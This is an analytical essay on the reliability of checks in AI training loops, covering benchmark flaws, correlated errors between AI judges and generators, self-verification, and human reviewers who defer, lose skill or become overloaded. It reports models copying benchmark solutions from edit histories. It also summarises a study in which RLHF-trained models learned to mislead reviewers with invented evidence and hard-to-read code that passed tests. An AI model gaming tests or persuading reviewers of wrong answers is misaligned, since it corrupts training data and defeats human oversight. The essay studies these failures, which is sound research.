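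The top-scoring model passed 80.3% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of these may have had weak tests, and others may have had solutions the model had already seen. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

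Benchmark tests are only a guide to the tests that developers use in training, which may be better or worse. In a training loop, a test that is too strict removes correct samples and may remove the task altogether, while one that is too weak lets wrong code into the training data in every round. An overly strict test can also favour memorised solutions over equally good new ones, when the only way to pass is to remember the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, it cited release notes in its reasoning for a parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention.

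### Shared error

When the verifier is a model, its mistakes can overlap with the generator's. Shared error is the verifier's false acceptance rate ψ, measured on wrong samples from the generator. It can be far higher than the rate on wrong samples from other sources.

Suppose a developer tests a judge on solutions with randomly inserted errors, and it accepts 10% of them. Suppose also that 70% of the generator's wrong answers come from misconceptions the judge shares, and the judge accepts 90% of these. The other 30% are random slips, and it accepts 10% of them, as in the test. Its shared error, the fraction of the generator's wrong answers it accepts, is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, compared with 0.1 in the test.

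| | Random errors | The generator's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate (ψ) | 10% | 66% |
| Discrimination (J) | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Breakdown point (p*) | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Wrong share of accepted data | 4.5% | 24% |

More rounds make little difference. If each new model copies the proportions in its training data, the slips almost disappear after one round. But the judge accepts misconceptions as often as correct answers, so the ratio between the two never changes, and the error rate settles at about 23%. If the judge had accepted only 10% of all errors, including misconceptions, the rate would have fallen to 0.5% after two rounds. Meanwhile, the judge's acceptance rate rises from 83% to 90%, which could be mistaken for progress.

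Testing a judge on good answers with artificial errors inserted is cheaper than having experts mark the generator's real outputs, but it produces the figure in the left-hand column, which makes the judge look better than it is.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models share many errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, and all of them missed the same 160. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had chosen among these at random, the most popular wrong answer would have attracted about 23% of them. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

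*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed results for 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more errors in common. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer mistakes, but ones more like those of a strong generator.

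*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a specialised field, where models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. The best single model scored 90.5%, and the vote could have fallen below it because the other models were weaker. But if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their errors independently, a majority vote would be right on more than 99% of questions. Voting therefore gives much less protection when judges share errors than when their errors are independent.

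These studies measure how models answer questions, not how they judge answers. The two are closely linked if a judge solves the problem itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. Suppose such a judge is wrong on half the questions the generator gets wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If the judge chose its wrong answers at random, it would accept about 17% (1/2 × 1/3) of the generator's wrong answers. If the two models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time when both were wrong, it would accept about 44%.

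A judge's preference for its own style could have a similar effect. If a judge gives higher marks to phrasing like its own, selection will reward that phrasing in every round, even when quality stays the same. To measure this, a developer could collect pairs of texts that people rate as equally good, with one text in each pair written in the judge's style, and count how often the judge prefers that text.

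Training a verifier on different data from the generator's reduces the errors they share but does not make the verifier accurate. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that each see only a small, unrepresentative part of the data, as could happen when hospitals cannot pool their records. Such a verifier selects samples that resemble its own part, which biases the selection. Its errors differ from the generator's but are still systematic, and training pulls the model towards them.

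### Models that check themselves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that a model can keep a training loop stable by filtering its own outputs, even when all the training data are synthetic. Such a filter seems to be the extreme case of shared error, since the model judges its outputs by its internal confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to them, with no outside check. Without enough real data, errors would otherwise grow exponentially from generation to generation. They also bound the error for finite samples and extend the analysis to language models.

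In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the original base model, which never changes, scores them. The scorer is a fixed reference point, like the verifier in Yi and colleagues' regression theory, which would explain why it can prevent runaway decline. But a loop of that kind ends up with the verifier's bias, and here the verifier has all the base model's misconceptions.

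Suppose a model answers two questions, each with one likely wrong answer. It answers question A correctly 60% of the time and question B correctly 40% of the time. It writes two answers to each question, and the next model trains on the one to which the original model assigns the higher probability.

| Round | Question A right | Question B right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
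| 1 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 97% | 3% | 50% |

The loop is stable and its average accuracy stays the same, but the model becomes nearly certain of a wrong answer to question B. Self-checking helps on average only if the most probable answer is right more often than a random sample from the model. It cannot recover a correct answer to which the model assigns a low probability.

Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue model also had difficulty picking out its own correct answers, but their news summariser benefited from choosing among its own summaries, so the result depends on the task.

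Sumit and colleagues measured how self-training affects a model's confidence. In each of five rounds, they had Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, answer 3,000 trivia questions and then trained it on its own answers. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but its accuracy on the 20% of questions it was most confident about fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. A filter that relied on the model's current confidence would therefore have become less reliable over the five rounds.

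Self-training does not have to make a model more confident. If a model trains once on exact samples from its own distribution, the average update is zero:

Σ p(y) × ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The sum runs over all possible answers y, p(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. Common answers appear more often in the data, but each one changes the model less, so the two effects cancel. Sumit and colleagues found that most of the extra confidence came from training on each answer twice, and the rest from a common sampling setting that leaves out unlikely words.

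Selecting confident answers also breaks this balance, because it makes answers that are already likely more common in the data. Sumit and colleagues first calibrated a model by rescaling its confidence to match its accuracy. They then compared training on the more confident half of each round's answers with training on a random half, for the same number of steps. After five rounds, average confidence was 4.6 percentage points above accuracy with the confident half and 0.3 points below it with the random half. Accuracy was almost the same, at 56.2% and 56.4%. This was a single run with one small model, and it dropped whole questions, whereas Fu and colleagues' method chooses among several answers to each question. The result shows that a filter meant to prevent collapse can make a model more overconfident, though it does not contradict Fu and colleagues' proof.

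Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found that improving a model's answers on a task did not bring a matching improvement in its ability to verify them. One reason, according to Wu and Raghunathan (2026) in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, is that training a model to catch its own errors requires examples of errors it does not yet recognise, which it cannot label itself. They also write that when a model repeatedly checks and revises an answer, the verifier's scores can rise while accuracy stays the same.

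*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports an experiment in which training loops had to recover a hidden rule from the data it generated. A loop that trained only on its own output hardly improved, while two loops with independent verification ended 0.45 and 0.46 higher in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. A loop's agreement with its own evidence did not show whether it was improving. One artificial task does not establish the title's broader claim about the limits of language models, but the result fits the rest of the evidence on self-checking.

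### The economics of AI checking AI

Even an unreliable AI judge can be attractive because it costs so little. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the cost of having a person verify a task as

human verification cost = w × t/S

where w is the expert's wage, t is how long it takes for the results to show whether the work was good, and S is the expert's experience. A task counts as verifiable if this cost is below what the organisation is willing to spend. The cost of an AI check falls as computing capacity grows, and the organisation uses whichever check is cheaper. Over time, more tasks come within the budget, and the measured share of verified work rises.

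Catalini and colleagues argue that this can hide a decline in quality. In the long run, they write the degree to which AI systems do what people intend as

τ = T/(T + ηΔ)

where T is the human time spent on oversight, Δ is the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to verify, and η is how strongly that gap pulls the systems away from people's intentions. If the checker and the system it checks fail in the same ways, they multiply η by a factor κ, which they assume to be much greater than 1.

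Suppose T = 1, η = 1 and Δ = 0.2, so that τ is 0.83. AI checks then reduce the measured gap to 0.05. If the checks are independent, τ rises to 0.95. If κ is 10, τ falls to 0.67, even though more work counts as verified. With these values, AI checking lowers τ whenever κ is above 4.

The argument is a sketch without supporting data, and nobody has measured κ. Studies of correlated errors make it plausible that κ is above 1 but do not give its size. A judge with shared errors can still be better than no judge, as the judge with a shared error of 66% reduced the share of wrong data from 30% to 24%. The danger is greater when such a judge replaces a better check, or when developers take its acceptance rate as a measure of quality.

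### Doing without human checking

Where an exact check exists, the case for leaving people out of the loop is strong. Catalini and colleagues use the term "easy verification" for domains in which checking an answer takes much less work than understanding how the system found it, and give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples. If a proof checker has already removed every invalid proof, a human reviewer can only make the filter worse. A reviewer who accepts 90% of correct proofs would discard one in ten without catching any errors. Protein folding is less clear-cut, because confirming a predicted structure usually means measuring the real protein in a laboratory, which is reliable but slow.

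An exact check still depends on judgement about what to check. If a model writes both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. For example, a model asked to sort names alphabetically might wrongly put all names with capital letters before the others. If it also writes tests that expect this order, the wrong code will pass every time, even though the program that runs the tests makes no mistakes.

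An exact check on one kind of work does not extend to others. Filtering a loop's output with a proof checker may make the model very good at writing formal proofs, but the checker cannot verify medical advice or a summary of a court case. Even in mathematics, it does not separate important theorems from trivial ones, so a loop that also writes its own problems could fill up with correct but worthless results.

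People therefore still have to examine the specifications, which takes a lot of work. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, yet at least 82 of the 500 tasks in the final set turned out to be flawed. In the later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers examined each of the 286 flagged tasks, forming their own view before reading the AI system's analysis.

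## Deference, lost skill and overload in human reviewers

Unlike a proof checker, which returns the same verdict on the same proof every time, a human reviewer gives verdicts that depend on attention, practice and the length of the queue, and working alongside a model can change all three. The filtering formulas treat φ and ψ as fixed, but a human reviewer's rates can shift from month to month even when the job and the written instructions stay the same.

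Deference means accepting the model's output without judging it independently, even though the reviewer could have done so. Skill loss is a decline in the ability to judge correctly, so the reviewer makes more mistakes even when trying hard. Overload means the reviewer is able and willing to check, but more samples arrive than one person has time to read.

A developer could tell deference, lost skill and overload apart by testing reviewers on samples whose correct verdicts are already known. Each reviewer would get 100 samples, plenty of time and an instruction to judge every one. Reviewers who defer or are overloaded should score as well as before, while those who have lost skill will score worse. Halving the normal workload would then separate deference from overload, because overloaded reviewers will start checking again and deferring ones probably won't.

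### What each failure does to the accepted data

If the reviewer from the earlier example, with φ = 0.90 and ψ = 0.20, checks the output of a model that is wrong 30% of the time, 8.7% of the accepted data are wrong.

If the reviewer accepts half of the samples without looking, both acceptance rates on that half are 1. Over all samples, φ is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.95, and ψ is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.60. Out of 1,000 samples, the reviewer accepts 665 correct ones and 180 wrong ones, so 21% of the accepted data are wrong. Discrimination falls in proportion to the share accepted without looking, here from 0.70 to 0.35. Even accepting one sample in ten without looking raises the wrong share of the accepted data from 8.7% to 11.7%.

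Given 700 correct and 300 wrong samples, a reviewer who has lost skill might accept 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The accepted data would then contain 490 correct and 120 wrong samples, so about 20% would be wrong.

The effect of overload depends on what the developer does with the unread samples. If the reviewer has time for only half the samples and the rest go into the training set anyway, the figures are the same as for deference. If the developer drops the unread half, the accepted set is as clean as before but half the size.

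| Reviewer | φ | ψ | J | p* | Share accepted | Wrong share of accepted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 69% | 8.7% |
| Waves half through | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 85% | 21% |
| Has lost skill | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 61% | 20% |
| Overloaded, unread half kept | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 85% | 21% |
| Overloaded, unread half dropped | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 35% | 8.7% |

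Deference and skill loss do about the same harm here, but deference raises the acceptance rate from 69% to 85%, while skill loss lowers it to 61%. A developer always knows the acceptance rate, so it is a useful clue to which problem is present, though it can mislead.

The acceptance rate also depends on how often the model is wrong. If its error rate fell from 30% to 8%, the attentive reviewer would accept 84% of its output. That is almost the same share as the reviewer who approves half without checking accepts at a 30% error rate. If the error rate rose to 41%, the attentive reviewer would accept 61%.

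Lost skill can also raise the acceptance rate. Some reviewers reject only when they spot a fault, so they accept more as they get worse at spotting faults. If φ stays at 0.90 and ψ rises from 0.20 to 0.50, such a reviewer accepts 78% of the samples, and 19% of the accepted data are wrong. A falling acceptance rate therefore points to lost skill or a worse model, but a rising one could have almost any of these causes.

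### How much unaided reviewers catch

A false acceptance rate of 0.20 is probably too low for difficult material. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews three trials in which researchers planted faults in scientific manuscripts and sent them to peer reviewers. In the first, 221 reviewers for a general medical journal found an average of two of eight weaknesses, and 16% found none. In the second, 203 reviewers caught an average of roughly three of ten major errors, and 68% missed that the conclusions did not follow from the results. In the third, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors before training, and short training courses improved this only modestly.

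These reviewers missed between two thirds and three quarters of the planted faults without any AI system to defer to. If ψ were 0.70 in the example above and φ stayed at 0.90, 25% of the accepted data would be wrong, more than in any row of the table. The comparison is loose, because a peer reviewer has to search a long paper for an unknown number of faults, while a person labelling training data usually judges one short answer. Still, it suggests that some human reviewers were weak filters to begin with, so a high miss rate is evidence of decline only if the reviewer used to miss fewer errors.

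### Reviewers who see a suggestion

Developers often show annotators a model's proposed label to save time. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments with a similar setup. Participants classified images made up of dark and light cells, some with help from an AI system that gave biased advice on images with a 40/60 split. The assisted group made more errors on those images than the unassisted group, but made almost none on the others. The task was easy, so lack of skill can't explain the errors.

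The pattern matters for filtering because the errors were all of one kind. A reviewer could have an excellent average ψ and still accept many of the model's mistakes on the items where the model was biased, which are the mistakes a filter most needs to remove. Real annotation is harder and more varied than counting cells, so the size of the effect may be different there.

Noticing that the system makes mistakes does not seem to be enough to prevent deference. In the follow-up study *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), 81.6% of participants who received no warning said afterwards that they had spotted errors in the AI system's advice, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%. Those who accepted the biased advice more readily also found it more helpful, but this is a correlation, and they may have called it helpful because they had relied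 on it.

Reviewers may defer more to better models. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job. The recruiters received AI recommendations of randomly assigned quality, and those with the lower-quality system were less likely to choose its recommended candidate automatically. Dell'Acqua uses the phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" for the inattention that comes with a reliable tool.

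Deference of this kind can cancel much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose the model's error rate falls from 30% to 10%. With an attentive reviewer, the share of accepted data that is wrong falls from 8.7% to 2.4%. If the improvement leads the reviewer to accept half of the samples without checking them, that share falls only to 6.6%. If the reviewer accepts nine in ten without checking, it rises to 9.4%, slightly worse than before the model improved. The recruiters were choosing among people, though, and nobody was going to train a model on their choices.

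An annotator can also defer by pasting the samples into a chatbot and submitting its verdict, which is an easy way to earn more when paid per item. The AI judge from the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 66% of the generator's own wrong ones. If an attentive annotator sends half of the items to that judge, the combined ψ is 0.43, and 17% of the accepted data are wrong. The developer would record all of these verdicts, including the judge's errors, as independent human checks.

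### Reviewers whom a model has learned to persuade

False acceptances can also rise even when reviewers work as hard as before. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared reviewers' verdicts on a model's output before and after the model was trained on people's ratings (RLHF).

In the question-answering task, 35 people recruited online read a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. Reviewers in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts. Each comparison used 250 questions.

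Training rewarded the question-answering models for high scores from one of two automatic stand-ins for a human judge. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

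| Task and source of the training reward | ψ before | ψ after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models were barely more accurate after training, but reviewers approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with consistent arguments and convincing but invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but still passed the students' tests.

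The reviewers were still checking, even though their acceptance rates look like deference. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The question-answering group used the full three minutes both times, so they could not have spent longer, and more time might have helped them.

In the first row of the table, reviewers may have accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. They reached the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time and accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers. Those figures imply a negative J unless the model was wrong on more than about 78% of these two-option questions, which would be much worse than guessing. If J was negative, a loop trained on the reviewers' verdicts would learn to give wrong answers. The calculation is approximate because Wen and colleagues measured ψ only on questions that the model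 got wrong both before and after training. In the programming task, the same calculation gives a positive J.

Of the studies described here, this one bears most directly on people who label training data, since RLHF depends on verdicts like these. It is limited by its small models (7 billion parameters), small groups and short time limits. In a control, Wen and colleagues trained the model on the correct verdicts instead, and it misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from training on fallible judgments, not from reinforcement learning itself.

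### Lost skill in colonoscopy

Evidence of skill loss comes mainly from medicine and programming. Some doctors who perform colonoscopies now use an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen to help them find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the system and in the three months after.

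The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, each doctor had already performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies.

The detection rate doesn't give ψ directly, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed. If 40% of patients in both periods had an adenoma, doctors failed to find any in 29% of those patients in the first period and 44% in the second. Finding nothing in a colonoscopy corresponds to accepting a sample, so the acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 77.6%. A developer who saw a similar rise could mistake lost skill for deference or for a better model.

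The comparison was not randomised, so the season, a change in the mix of patients or some other trend over those months could have lowered the rate. If the doctors tended to use the AI system on higher-risk patients, the remaining patients would also have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers did not expect the drop and collected no data on its cause. One of them, Romańczyk, suggested to Fortune (2025) that the doctors had become used to looking for the green box that the system draws around a suspicious area, like drivers who rely on GPS, but Fortune notes that this is speculation.

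According to the study, regular use of such tools can leave clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without them. Reduced motivation would not strictly be skill loss, since the doctors might still find as many adenomas if they tried as hard as before. For a training loop, the distinction matters mostly for the remedy, because in both cases the reviewer now misses more, even when there is no AI output to defer to.

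### Skill that people never acquire

A programmer who learns with an AI assistant may never develop the skill. Scientific American describes a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic, which Shen and Tamkin published in 2026 as *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. The researchers asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic coding task with a library that was new to them. All could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers prompted half to use an AI assistant as well. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%.

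The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. Code reviewers need that ability, so the result is relevant to filtering even though nobody in the trial reviewed anything. The trial covered one short task and a quiz soon afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last or whether engineers would catch up with practice. A company that recruits reviewers who learned to program with AI help might start with a higher ψ than it had with the previous generation, even if no individual reviewer got worse.

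Long-term use of automation can erode skills even when it doesn't involve modern AI. Scientific American also describes a 2018 study in which Rinta-Kahila's team examined accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, the accountants could no longer do several routine tasks.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months, with 21 to 36 people in each round. They report that confidence in checking answers to hard problems fell over that period. On the most complex problem, belief that an answer was correct exceeded accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. Because the study had no control group and different people took part in different rounds, it cannot show that AI use caused either result. It does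 illustrate a problem with asking reviewers how confident they are, since people can be sure of wrong answers.

### Overload in code review

The best data on workload come from programming, where colleagues normally review each proposed change, called a pull request, before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of merged pull requests. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

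By the end of the period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many developers were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The company made up the difference mainly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
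| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have a fixed capacity for careful review and to handle the extra work with quick approvals. But a silent approval can also follow a careful reading that found no faults, and the records do not show which approvals were careful.

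The effect on quality depends on how many faults those approvals caught. If 30% of changes have a fault, human reviewers who look at a change have the attentive reviewer's rates, and automated review catches no faults, then the faulty share of accepted code would rise from about 12% to 17% as human coverage falls from 89% to 68%. If silent approvals also catch no faults, the share would rise from about 23% to 27%. Automated reviewers surely catch some faults, so the actual increase was probably smaller.

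He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow a change written by AI. Both measures are crude because they miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and the share of undone changes can shrink just because the total number of changes grows.

Overload explains these data better than deference to AI does. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. The labelled changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Reviewers seem to have checked AI-written code at least as carefully, but they could not keep up with all of it. The comparison is imperfect because the company applied the labels itself, and by the end about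 90% of pull requests had one. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically, which was a management decision rather than a lapse by reviewers.

This is one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, but surveys suggest that others feel the same pressure. Developers who took part in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that larger and more numerous AI-assisted changes led to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who had adopted AI review tools reported no less difficulty keeping up. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of respondents called low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one. Both surveys measure how reviewers feel, so neither shows how many faults got through review.

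Some organisations have abandoned human review. *Level Up!* quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

A developer with a cheap generator can often discard the training samples that nobody has read, which may help labelling teams. A company under pressure to ship code can't simply do the same with unread pull requests. In the table of failures, dropping the unread half kept the share of wrong samples at 8.7%. However, a team with a target for the number of samples may keep the unread ones.

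### When it pays a reviewer to stop checking

Reviewers can defer to AI because of ordinary incentives, without laziness or misplaced trust. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who knows exactly how reliable the AI system is and acts in their own best interest.

The worker chooses d, the probability of handing a task to the AI system, and s, the effort spent on checking its output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Working alone, the worker succeeds with probability p_w, and the AI system succeeds with probability p_a. When the worker catches an AI error, they redo the task themselves. The overall chance of success is

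(1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × D(s) × p_w

where D(s) is the share of AI errors that the worker catches with effort s. The last term covers tasks that the AI system got wrong and the worker then caught and put right. Extra effort brings diminishing returns, and a parameter α measures how good the worker is at checking. Success brings the worker a benefit, failure a loss, and every kind of effort has a cost.

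The worker's payoff is linear in d, the amount of work delegated, so the best choice is always to delegate everything or nothing. Huang and colleagues show that workers fall into three groups: those who do the task by hand, those who delegate and check, and those who delegate without checking. A tiny change in ability can move a worker from one group to another, so the quality of the work can change abruptly.

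Their default numbers show how better checking can lead to worse work. The worker succeeds 75% of the time alone, and the AI system succeeds 65% of the time. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. Doing the task by hand might lower one worker's payoff by 1.1.

- With α = 0.30, checking is too inefficient to be worthwhile, so the worker does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time.
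- With α = 0.32, delegating and checking pays slightly better. The worker catches about 31% of the AI system's errors, and the success rate falls to 65% + 35% × 31% × 75%, or about 73%.
- With α at about 0.40, the worker catches enough errors to bring the success rate back to 75%, and beyond that it keeps improving.

The worker gains from the switch at 0.32 because it saves effort, but the employer gets more failures. Huang and colleagues assume that employers care more about success than the worker does, and less about the worker's effort. If both had the same priorities, the worker's choice would also suit the employer.

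A better AI system can have the same effect. For a worker who cannot detect AI errors and for whom manual work costs 1.25, delegating becomes worthwhile when the AI system's success rate rises from 65% to 67%. The success rate of the work then drops from 75% to 67%. This agrees with Dell'Acqua's finding that recruiters with a better system paid less attention, although the recruiters may have had other reasons.

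For someone who reviews training data, doing the task by hand corresponds to working out the answer before looking at the AI's. In the example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker. In low-stakes labelling, if it were worth only 1 to an annotator paid a flat fee per item, and redoing a task still cost 1.1, catching an error would cost more than it earned. The model predicts that the annotator would then accept everything unchecked, however skilled they were.

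When Huang and colleagues limit the worker's total time, manual work and thorough checking can become impossible, so the worker also shifts towards delegation. Overload can therefore look just like deference. Workers who overestimate the AI system also delegate more. If delegating itself carries a rising burden, the sudden switch becomes gradual, but the main pattern remains.

In the model, the worker never mistakes a correct AI answer for a wrong one, so φ is always 1. Human reviewers do reject correct answers, which would make checking less attractive than the model assumes.

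Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the theory's parameters from records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays, but they do not test the theory. The clinician alone diagnosed all 14 conditions correctly in 17 cases, the AI system alone in 14, and the clinician with access to the AI system's output in 15. With the AI system, the clinician spent about a third less time per case. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician catches about 9% of AI errors, but that estimate depends on the one-case difference between 14 and 15.

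### People who edit when they should accept

Other evidence points against over-delegation. Wen and colleagues' reviewers had a financial stake in each verdict and kept checking even when checking did not help. In another trial, run by Ali Merali at Yale University, people changed a model's work when they would have done better to accept it.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions, such as revising a report or interpreting a statistical test. Some worked alone, and the others could use one of 13 language models through a plain chat window. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. Graders applied the same criteria to answers that the models produced on their own.

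On analytical tasks, people working alone averaged 3.52. People working with a model averaged 4.34, and the average was about the same whichever model they had. Models working alone scored about half a point higher for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best averaged above 6. People improved the drafts of weak models, which scored around 3.5 alone, and made the drafts of the strongest models worse.

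This is surprising given the pay. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable result and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more. With the best models, pasting in the model's answer should usually have earned the bonus, so the rational worker in Huang and colleagues' theory would have done it. Participants may not have been able to tell that the model's draft was better than their own work, or they may have written worse prompts than Merali did. The study also spread only about 500 people across many models, so each model had few users and a modest improvement with better models could have gone undetected.

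Merali's trial is relevant to correction, but it gives no estimate of φ or ψ because its participants were not asked to find errors. In Gillman and colleagues' theory, an ideal corrector pulls each sample towards the best possible model. Merali's participants seem to have pulled the output towards their own standard instead. That helps while the model is worse than the people correcting it, but once the model is better, their corrections add new errors to the training data.

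## When the reviewer's judgement drifts toward the model

Merali's participants seem to have pulled a model's drafts back toward their own standard. But someone who reads a model's answers every working day may come to share its idea of a good answer. Yi and colleagues proved that a verifier with a fixed belief brings the model to that belief, so if the belief changes, the loop's end point changes too.

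Drift in a reviewer's judgement differs from deference, lost skill and overload because the reviewer may check every sample carefully, but against a standard that came partly from the model.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that human checking will fail in this way has four premises:

1. The reviewer supplies the pull toward the truth.
2. The reviewer's standard moves toward the model.
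3. The reviewer's approvals become training data.
4. Nothing else supplies the truth.

If all four conditions hold, the reviewer and the model converge somewhere between their starting points. Their agreement is then no evidence that either is right.

The reviewer pulls the model toward the truth wherever no program can check the output, as with most summaries and advice. The strength of that pull varies a lot, and some of Wen and colleagues' reviewers may even have pulled away from the truth.

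There is less evidence that people's standards shift than that people defer to the model. The clearest sign is that people who had received biased advice about images of dark and light cells kept making the same errors after the advice stopped. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites other research in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant changed their opinions on the subject. But opinions often have no correct answer to drift away from, and neither result shows how far a professional reviewer's standard moves over months of work.

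Approvals become training data in RLHF. It is less clear whether they do for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask a user to approve some of the steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. Evaluation affects which version a developer keeps, though it is not training.

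The weakest premise is that reviewers are the only source of truth. Most loops contain some reference data, faulty programs can crash, and customers complain. These signals are scarcest where human judgement is most needed, such as in deciding whether a summary has left out the point of an article.

### A small model of a drifting reviewer

The model below is this text's own illustration, with assumed numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data. Put the truth at 0 and describe the reviewer and the model by one number each. In every round, the model trains on what the reviewer accepts and keeps 80% of its distance from the reviewer, as in the earlier example with a lenient verifier. The reviewer then closes a share β of the remaining gap, where β is the drift rate:

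new model = reviewer + 0.8 × (model − reviewer)

new reviewer = reviewer + β × (new model − reviewer)

The gap shrinks by a factor of 0.8 × (1 − β) per round. Adding up all the reviewer's steps gives the point where the two meet:

meeting point = reviewer's start + w × (model's start − reviewer's start), where w = 0.8β/(0.2 + 0.8β)

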